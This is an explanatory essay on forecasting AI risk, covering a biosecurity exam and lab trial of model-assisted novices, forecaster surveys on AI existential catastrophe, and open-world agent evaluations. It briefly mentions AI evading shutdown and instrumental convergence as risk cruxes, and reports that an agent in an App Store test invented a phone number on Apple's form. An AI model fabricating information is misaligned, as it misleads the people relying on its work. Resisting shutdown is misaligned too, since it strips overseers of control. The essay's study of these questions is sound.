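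The survey's condition was stricter because the model had to match the best of five teams. The institute checked this with SecureBio and found that o3 had matched a group of top-performing virologists by April 2025. This happened within months of the survey, at least five years earlier than most of the experts had predicted.

By their own numbers, they should then have raised their estimates of the risk about fivefold. A later survey by the same institute gives some reason to doubt that people did. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists surveyed after August 2025. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this question also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. This panel had a different make-up, so the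 result doesn't prove that anyone ignored their own forecast. But if the exam result had been as alarming as the first panel expected, the second panel's estimate should have been much higher.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The second panel had been asked to forecast a more direct test. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran it between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, came in for 39 four-hour sessions. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or were much shorter.

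After all the participants had taken a four-hour course on using language models, the researchers randomly split them into two groups. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked.

The tasks used low-risk materials to represent steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. Scientists judged each sample against written criteria without knowing which group it came from. The preregistered main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

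| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus that can't replicate by itself | 12% | 18% |

The first row represents five people without models and four with them. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference for growing cells was significant, and 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. People with models also finished that task about six days earlier.

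### What five successes against four can show

One possibility is that the models made no difference and everyone had the same 5.9% chance of completing the core tasks, the rate for the two groups combined (9 out of 153). Another is that the models doubled the chance, from 4% to 8%. The actual result, five completions in one group and four in the other, is about 2.6 times as probable under the first possibility as under the second. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should end up only 72% confident that the models made no difference. The result is only about seven times as probable with no effect as it is even with a tripling, from 3% to 9%.

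The results do count against much larger effects. Before they came in, the median forecaster on the second panel expected 27% of the people with models to succeed. If that had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million.

The trial had so little power because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19% of participants would succeed without models and 40% with them, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. At the success rate they found in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

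Hong and colleagues got more information from the data by pooling all five tasks, including a warm-up and a measurement exercise. In this analysis, access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped somewhat, but they may have had no effect, done some harm, or doubled the success rate. The researchers chose to pool the tasks after low completion rates had weakened the planned analysis, so this result deserves less weight than a preregistered one.

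The group with models was ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps into which the researchers divided the tasks. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a few extra people who make a good start can put their group ahead on a whole series of steps. Still, the result is consistent with the pooled estimate. It also matters for the larger dispute, because an amateur outside a trial may have more than eight weeks to get past the last step.

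### Forecasters expected far more

The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected make it harder for anyone to claim afterwards that the result was obvious.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the furthest off about how many beginners would succeed, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they expected the smallest relative benefit from the models. They predicted a rise from 30% to 40%, a factor of about 1.3, which is close to the 1.4 in the pooled analysis. The superforecasters expected success to double. With only 17 virologists, this could easily be chance, but it suggests that a person can be badly wrong about how many beginners will succeed and still be roughly right about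 how much a chatbot will help them.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the result and gave new estimates of the risk of a major outbreak. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change is modest given that the result surprised most of them, but the question also covered laboratory accidents, which have little to do with amateurs or chatbots. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers by then, so the trial may not be the only cause.

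### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

The obvious explanation for the gap between the exam and trial results is tacit knowledge. A model can correctly identify why an experiment failed and still be unable to teach someone to handle cells. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that beginners benefit from watching someone do the work.

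But the results for the separate tasks don't fit this explanation very well. Growing cells takes careful handling and a trained eye, and the researchers had expected beginners to find it difficult. Yet more than half managed it without AI, and it was also the task where models seemed to help most. Models did worst at assembling DNA, which begins with a decision people can make entirely at a computer.

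In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' conversations and notebooks to see what had happened. In the original data, 56 people in the group with models had requested the right materials for this task, but only 12 completed it. Many of the other 44, who seemed to have failed at the bench, had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Counting only those 29, the success rate at the hands-on stage rises from 21% to 41%.

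Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the higher figure is an upper limit, because some who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Even so, about half of those who requested materials had lost their chance of success before manual skill could matter, often after following bad advice from a model. The 2026 models reportedly no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts, so Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift. SecureBio, which carried out the analysis with the research organisation RAND, also helped to write the virology exam, so it has some stake in whether the exam was a good warning.

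Some participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the group with models never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to show a model. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. This is weak evidence that better use would not have helped, because people who are struggling probably ask more questions.

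Beginners can get useful answers from a model when the whole task is on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models were about four times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). A beginner can hand in a model's answer on such a test without understanding it, but in a laboratory they have to act on the answer, notice when it is wrong and work out what to ask next.

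### Which test should count?

After the exam results came out, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, which helped produce the exam, told Chow that models were acquiring "a concerning amount of practical knowledge". He said it would be reckless for companies not to have good safeguards within six months. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, expected that many more people, with much less training, would be able to handle and manipulate viruses. The exam supports Hendrycks's claim about what models know, but Inglesby's prediction was about what people can do with them, and the trial found little sign of it with the models of summer 2025.

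The trial also does not confirm the opposite view, that tacit knowledge keeps amateurs out, although Rodriguez and colleagues report that some people took it that way. It compared two groups of beginners, and neither group's results show whether the people who failed lacked skill or had bad advice. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and nobody had to complete a whole project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

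Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, takes a position between these two in his post for METR. He calls trials perhaps "first among equals" but doesn't think they can replace other evidence. He thinks exams used to help rule out danger, because a model that knows less than an expert probably can't guide a beginner as an expert would. Once models outscore the experts, the same exam can no longer rule out danger, though it doesn't prove that the models are dangerous either.

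The trial has the opposite weakness to the exam. A large effect would have been hard to dismiss, because beginners would have done actual laboratory work. A small or absent effect is more ambiguous, since participants may take months to learn to use a model well, and other people may build better tools around it. In 2025 the models passed the exam and the trial found no clear effect, so each test produced the less informative of its two possible results.

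Developers still use the exam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says that Beam's score on the questions without images was among the highest of any model. The report describes the exam as a measure of practical knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability", which is a more careful claim than many people made about o3.

### The models change before the results arrive

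A developer can give a new model the exam as soon as it is trained, but the trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run. Righetti counted four leading models released while it was under way. Participants got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out, but had GPT-5 for only the last few weeks and Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the final session. The results showed how AI had affected beginners' work the previous summer, but anyone deciding whether to release a new model needed results for that model.

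The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology exam and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. Righetti thinks the shortage of people who can run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money. He proposes a trial about every six months, with exams for each model released in between. If a trial then showed a large effect, developers could tighten the safeguards on models they had already released. He points out that this works only if they can still change those safeguards. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, can't take them back.

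In Active Site's post about the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the researchers say they are committed to repeating it. As of November 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's models.

The forecasters have already recorded how they would react to a repeat of the experiment. If 25% of people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% without, the median forecaster would put the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, the figure would be 1.3%, slightly below the 1.5% that the first panel had linked to a written exam.

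The forecasters don't expect either result. Their median forecast was that 7% of the group with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, only a result of exactly five successes would fall within that range. The forecasters may have overreacted to the first trial, especially if Rodriguez and colleagues are right that its models failed partly because of mistakes that newer ones don't make. A repeat with several hundred people would test that disagreement well, if Active Site can finish it before newer models replace the ones it is testing.

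## The search for questions that would change minds about AI risk

The forecasters in the biology study estimated how a second trial would change their minds about one kind of catastrophe. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with a larger dispute, over whether AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin civilisation by 2100. It brought together people whose forecasts differed by a factor of more than 100 and asked them to look for events before 2030 that would change those forecasts. They found few such events, partly for mathematical reasons.

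Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) as a follow-up to a forecasting tournament that the institute ran in 2022. In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly brought the two groups' forecasts closer. Some readers, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk.

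The new project was smaller and more intensive. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. For eight weeks the participants read, argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

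Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The median forecast among sceptics rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, and the median among concerned participants fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six credited the response of politicians and the public to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

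### Scoring a question

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the chance that an event would happen, nearly always by 2030, and gave their forecast of a catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated what the forecast should be if the event didn't happen. They could do this because a consistent person's current forecast is the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

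forecast now = c × forecast if yes + (1 − c) × forecast if no

Here c is the chance of the event. Value of information measures how much a person should expect the answer to change their forecast. These formulas, with logarithms to base 10, reproduce the published figures:

D(new, old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

value of information = c × D(if yes, now) + (1 − c) × D(if no, now)

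D measures how far a forecast has moved. One concerned participant, whom the researchers call Yael, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9%. One question was whether evaluators would find certain dangerous abilities in AI models. Yael gave this a 31.5% chance and would raise the risk forecast to 30.5% if they did and lower it to 19.4% if they didn't. The two values of D are 0.0066 and 0.0016, so the question's value to Yael is 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016, or about 0.0032.

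The number means little without knowing the most that any question could be worth. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.234 to Yael, so the evaluators' answer is worth 1.35% of that. Rosenberg and colleagues report both this percentage and the raw value. They chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. In raw units, however, the second change counts for nearly nine times as much as the first. As a share of the oracle's value to the person making each change, the first is 4.9% and the second 0.8%, so the percentage ranks them as intended.

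Many questions had no value at all for some people. One participant, called Eve in the project's data archive (the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*), gave a 15% chance to a cyberattack that would kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030, but would have kept the same 3% forecast of catastrophe whether or not it happened.

### Which events would matter

The table shows median answers for some of the questions. "Risk" is the forecast of catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens. Each median can come from a different person, so small differences from the starting forecasts of 0.1% and 25% are not meaningful.

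| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Computing power needed for top results in a major field falls 100-fold within a month | 2% | 0.3% | 15% | 32% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
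| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI alone writes five review articles and five hit apps | 5% | 0.2% | 20% | 21% |

Alignment here means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Solving it would reassure the concerned group more than anything else in the table, but it wouldn't change the median sceptic's view of the risk.

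The first event would occur if METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project concluded by the end of 2030 that leading models had all three abilities. Whether it happened mattered to both groups. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments that AI would seek power, but a demonstration would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold. The concerned group expected such abilities to appear, so several more years without them would be reassuring. Some also thought a positive finding would be partly good news, because it would mean evaluators were catching the problem in time.

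One sceptic, James, objected that a model might have these abilities only very weakly, or might never use them to harm anyone. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong thought one of the detailed criteria was much harder to meet than the others for models built to run on specialised hardware. Two people could therefore agree on the question and still disagree about whether a model had passed.

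More than half of each group saw little connection between 4% economic growth in the US and the risk of catastrophe, although growth had seemed a natural crux and Yudkowsky and Christiano had considered betting on it. Participants also pointed out that growth had reached 4% in the late 1990s without AI.

The researchers also asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, which would be harder to dismiss than slower growth. The concerned group's median forecast was a 43% chance and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Ten participants thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight of lower risk, and four of neither. Some reasoned that AI this useful would have to be powerful enough to be dangerous, and others that people must have learned to control it.

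Many capability milestones failed as shared cruxes because they hardly changed the sceptics' forecasts. The median concerned participant gave one programming milestone a 65% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 70%. The concerned group's median risk forecast was 25% if AI reached the milestone and 16% if it didn't, but the sceptics' was 0.12% either way. Poor wording may explain some of the low scores. Both groups cared about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, but a question about published examples of it had no value for the median person in either group. One concerned participant thought such examples would be easy to produce.

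For the median person in each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group would pay most attention to the five alignment researchers, and the sceptics to whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament had reached 5%. Presumably both groups thought these people would change their minds only if they had seen good evidence. But such questions are close to useless for testing the larger dispute, because they don't specify what that evidence would be.

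### Would the answer bring two people closer?

A question can be informative to two people and still drive them apart. Value of discrimination is the amount by which their disagreement should shrink, on average, once they know the answer. The measure of disagreement between forecasts a and b is:

disagreement = (a − b) × log(odds of a ÷ odds of b)

This equals D(a, b) + D(b, a). Each term is how much one person's forecasting score would improve if they adopted the other's view and the other was right. The main example pairs Yael with Blake, a sceptic, on the question about METR.

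| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake gave the event a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into 22.2% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The expected disagreement afterwards is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is just over 5% less than before. They applied that percentage to the gap of 22.7 points and reported that the question would close about 1.2 points of it. Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives about 1.0 points instead.

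This was one of the best questions they found. Counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour versions, it was the most convergent question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. But Blake and Yael would converge only if the evaluators don't find the abilities and Yael becomes less worried. If the evaluators do find them, the two will be further apart than before.

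Even that convergence depends on whose probability one uses. People with consistent forecasts can't expect their forecasts to rise or fall on average, because if they did, they should have changed them already. The expected gap therefore stays at 22.7 points using Yael's probability of 31.5%, but falls to 20.9 using Blake's 15%. Most of the convergence comes from Blake's belief that Yael will turn out to have been too worried about the near future.

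The same arithmetic can produce a negative value. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30% and gave a 20% chance that the five alignment researchers would become much less worried. If they did, Riley would drop to 15%, and if they didn't, Riley would rise to 33.8%. Claire, a sceptic, started at 0.0000001% and wouldn't move in either case. Claire gave only a 1% chance that the researchers would become much less worried, so the combined probability was low. By this calculation, Claire and Riley should expect to disagree about 10% more once they knew the answer.

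### Why a strong shared crux is rare

The averaging rule implies that a sceptic with a very low forecast must think any event that would raise it greatly is unlikely. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12%, the group's final median, would move to 10% on learning that some event had happened. The chance of the event multiplied by 10% can't exceed 0.12%, so the sceptic can give the event at most a 1.2% chance. If they gave it a 5% chance, their current forecast should already be at least 0.5%.

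The median sceptic would have raised their forecast to 1.3% if, by 2030, AI had caused two separate disasters with large and increasing numbers of deaths, but gave this about a 0.25% chance. The event was a poor crux because it was so unlikely, even though it would have increased the sceptic's forecast more than tenfold. Someone whose forecast is 20% has much more room to move and could, without contradicting themselves, give an 80% chance to an event that would lower it to 2%.

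Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% and a concerned person at 20% have found a perfect crux. Both would move to 50% if some event happened before 2030 and to 0.1% if it didn't. For their present forecasts to be consistent, the sceptic must give the event a 0.04% chance and the concerned person about 40%. Their disagreement about 2100 would then come entirely from their disagreement about whether the event will happen before 2030.

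The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that if the answer to one question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. That follows if both sides give the event a similar chance, but not if one says 0.04% and the other 40%. On a few questions, the groups were nearly that far apart. In a ten-minute version of the METR question, the medians were 1% and 40%. The bigger obstacle was that the groups would have interpreted the result differently. After a positive finding, the median sceptic would put AI risk at 1% and the median concerned participant would put it at 25%.

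Individuals had better cruxes than their groups did. For at least half of the concerned participants, at least one question would provide 5% or more of the information an oracle could, and for at least half of the sceptics the figure was nearly 10%. A question would provide about 5%, for example, if a person who put the risk at 25% saw a 20% chance of an event that would lower their estimate to about 6%, and would otherwise raise it to about 30%. The best question differed from person to person, so two friends who disagree about AI might find a more useful crux than any that works for both camps.

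Rosenberg and colleagues also didn't ask how views would change if several events occurred together. The effects of the individual events can't simply be added, because if AI evades shutdown, it probably also writes other AI systems. Still, a series of surprises might change a sceptic's mind much more than any single one.

### What the two groups disagreed about

The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the groups didn't understand each other. In a survey at the end, each side gave the best arguments for both positions, and its summary of the other side's case mostly matched what that side had said. This is moderately good evidence against a simple misunderstanding, although three concerned participants and one sceptic were dissatisfied with the other group. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed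 an important omission in the sceptics' summary of the concerned case. It left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity will survive only if many things go right.

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen before 2030. They often did, but learning the answer to any one question would have removed only a small part of their disagreement about 2100.

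The third explanation, that the two groups disagreed about the longer term, had more support. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, at least in cognitive work (the median sceptic put the probability at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and long delays before companies and governments put new systems to use.

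This helps explain why so many capability milestones made bad cruxes. A sceptic who already expects very capable AI this century learns little about the risk of catastrophe when such AI arrives on schedule, or even somewhat early.

The groups disagreed less when the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives.

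| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The figures are medians of separate answers, so they don't add up exactly. The agreement in the last row partly reflects the broad definition, which covers a miserable population as well as a dead one, so it doesn't show that the sceptics thought extinction was merely being postponed. Their point that it's hard to kill every last person explains only part of the gap. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median was 1% and the other group's was 32%.

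The fourth explanation was that the groups disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Sceptics argued that humanity would die out only if a long chain of things went wrong, and that such chains are rare. Concerned participants replied that a long chain of things must go right for humanity to survive alongside something much more intelligent. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

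Rosenberg and colleagues observed that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Another reader on the forum objected that this shows a general difference in worldview only if the concerned group reasons the same way about other subjects. A third suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, whatever kind of argument they usually prefer. The Forecasting Research Institute proposed testing whether the difference appears in other debates. Until someone does, the fourth explanation mostly describes the disagreement without explaining what causes it.

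### Asking experts for better questions

The participants may have missed the best questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate project in which the institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. Each gave a forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 and named events that would change that forecast substantially. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, although the estimate could assume that an earlier event in the chain had happened. This requirement excludes most of the alarming but very unlikely events that made poor cruxes for the sceptics.

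The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions that someone could resolve objectively, and asked eight superforecasters to rate them. They then compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones.

| Question | Average share of what an oracle could tell |
|---|---|
| From the interviews: AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 6.3% |
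| From the interviews: AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or freedom of movement | 3.6% |
| From the interviews: revenue from deep learning | 1.7% |
| Most informative popular question: success in aligning very advanced AI | 0.28% |
| Popular question: a long-running bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |

Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from forecasting sites, and chance would produce a difference this large only about 2.5% of the time. This is encouraging, but the forecasting-site questions are easy to beat because people there often choose questions that are interesting in themselves. With only eight raters, one or two people can also strongly affect an average. The 6.3% can't be compared directly with the earlier project's percentages for whole groups, because those were medians.

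The interviews also took a great deal of work and didn't produce a question that clearly mattered to both sides. The superforecasters tended to favour questions about concrete harm. The experts valued some of those too, but they were more interested in advanced capabilities and whether anyone had aligned them. McCaslin and colleagues call this evidence weak, but it matches what the sceptics and concerned participants had said in the adversarial collaboration.

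### The forecasts that have come due

Most of the questions in the adversarial collaboration run until 2030. Evaluators could answer yes to the METR question at any time, but they can't answer no until the end of that year. Some forecasts from the 2022 tournament can already be checked. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025.

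Other benchmarks seem to have surprised them too. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, reports that the institute scored some of the tournament's forecasts in September 2025 and that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. According to the same account, superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred.

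A concerned person could reasonably conclude that the superforecasters don't understand how fast AI is improving. But the sceptics in the 2023 project had mostly said that such milestones wouldn't change their forecasts of catastrophe, so they could accept the bad score and stay near 0.1% without contradicting themselves. They would still have to explain why their judgment should be better for 2100 than it was for 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute left open how much accurate forecasts of the next few years should increase trust in a forecast for the end of the century.

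People may also react differently from how they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues propose returning to their forecasters as the questions begin to resolve in 2030 and comparing the forecasters' actual updates with their predicted ones. The biosecurity surveys support doing this, because the virology exam result seems to have changed forecasts much less than experts had said it would.

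## From a failed search for disagreement to tests of AI agents doing research

The two groups in the 2023 project found few events before 2030 that would bring their forecasts closer together. In July 2025, some better-known opponents who disagreed wildly about the long-term future of AI couldn't even find a strong disagreement about the next few years. One of them has since begun testing whether AI agents can do AI research, which may be the nearest thing the two sides have to a shared crux.

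Thomas Larsen and Sayash Kapoor met at a two-day workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Larsen co-wrote "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Scott Alexander, who won the bet on image models, was another co-author. Kapoor wrote "AI as Normal Technology" with his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, also attended the workshop, and later that year he brought both sides together to write Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. According to a note in the essay, they were "all quite surprised when the effort failed".

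### Why opposite views predict similar years

AI 2027 predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI has fully automated AI research. Its writers agree with Kapoor and Narayanan that until then, AI will behave much like a normal technology. When AI automates one part of research, the next part will hold people up, so research as a whole will speed up only moderately.

They also expect the change to come later than their title suggests. The essay defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Three of the AI 2027 authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for its arrival. Everyone who signed the essay therefore thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world would still look much as it did in 2025.

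People who agree on "probably not" can still disagree widely. Suppose one person gives strong AGI a 35% chance of arriving before 2029 and another gives it 2%. Both can accept the sentence. If strong AGI arrives by then, the likelihood ratio is 17.5 in favour of the first person, but nobody will need a test to settle the question at that point. If it doesn't arrive, the ratio is only about 1.5 in favour of the second. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same trouble with their proposed bet on economic growth.

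Several of the other agreements are just as loose. The essay says it is "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system will match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and perhaps on ARC-AGI-3 too. None of its authors would be that surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Someone who gives either outcome a 30% chance could accept the same statement about it as someone who gives it 80%.

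The benchmark prediction has held up well so far. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory software, about a year after the essay appeared. But both sides had allowed for such a result, so it doesn't favour either.

They disagree about what such scores mean. Kapoor and Narayanan think benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure the ability people take them to measure. An AI system might resolve the programming issues in SWE-Bench better than any human and still be unable to replace software engineers. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least another 50 years. AI 2027 accepts that there is a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness but considers it smaller. It treats some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, as important evidence of how close AI is to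 automating AI research.

Both sides do consider recursive self-improvement through automated research very important. The AI 2027 forecast depends on it. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, because they expect other bottlenecks to slow progress, but they admit that if recursive self-improvement happens, they are more likely to be wrong about AI in general.

A reader of Asterisk suggested how to make this more precise. Suppose AI handles 60% to 70% of the tasks in AI research by 2027, including debugging and running experiments, but people still have to supply the creative ideas. Would AI 2027 still predict a sudden acceleration, or would this count as normal technology? The essay ended with a promise that the two sides would keep working together on metrics to show which future was coming.

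### One long task instead of hundreds of short ones

In 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and 15 other researchers launched a project called CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations. None of the AI 2027 authors is on the team, so CRUX isn't the joint set of metrics. But one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, took part in conversations that informed the project, and Carlini commented on the design of its first test.

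In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues explain that they wanted an alternative to benchmarks because high scores can overstate what a model can do. A benchmark designer has to specify each task precisely and let a program check the answer, but real work is rarely so well specified. Developers can also then train models on similar tasks, as may have happened with ARC-AGI, and some platforms that host benchmarks are also used for training.

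Benchmarks can also understate what AI agents can do. An agent may fail a web task because it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, even if it could do the rest. In a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, nobody can help the agent past such obstacles. Spending thousands of dollars on each task would also be too expensive, so a benchmark won't show what an agent could do with a large budget.

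The team's alternative is the open-world evaluation. They look for five features: the agent works in the real world instead of a sealed test environment, the task would take a person days or weeks, there are only one or a few tasks, people can step in when the agent gets stuck, and the evaluators judge the agent mainly by reading the record of what it did. A test doesn't need all five. Kapoor and colleagues count Carlini's attempt to have Claude write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run, even though it took place in a sealed environment.

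Carlini's test also shows how easily people can disagree about a result of this kind. For about $20,000, Claude produced a compiler that could compile Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. Critics complained that it couldn't compile "hello world", a standard beginner's program, without extra setup. Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed partly because Carlini hadn't clearly said what he was measuring. The compiler was impressive as evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined job, but less impressive as software that someone might want to use.

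For their own first test, they asked an agent to publish an app in Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy because they wanted to know whether the agent could handle certificates, forms, a privacy policy and Apple's reviewers. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, with a virtual Mac and its own email account.

The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple in 45 minutes. Apple took ten days to approve it, and the agent checked the app's status every five minutes during that time. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, and most of the test's total cost of about $1,000 went on these checks. Partway through, without being told to, the agent found a way of monitoring the app that cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

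The agent made two notable errors. It couldn't find login details it had already been given, so a person had to help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for a real one, and Apple approved the app anyway. The team stepped in four other times, but only because of Apple's rules or faults in their own setup. The finished app worked well apart from a sound switch that did nothing.

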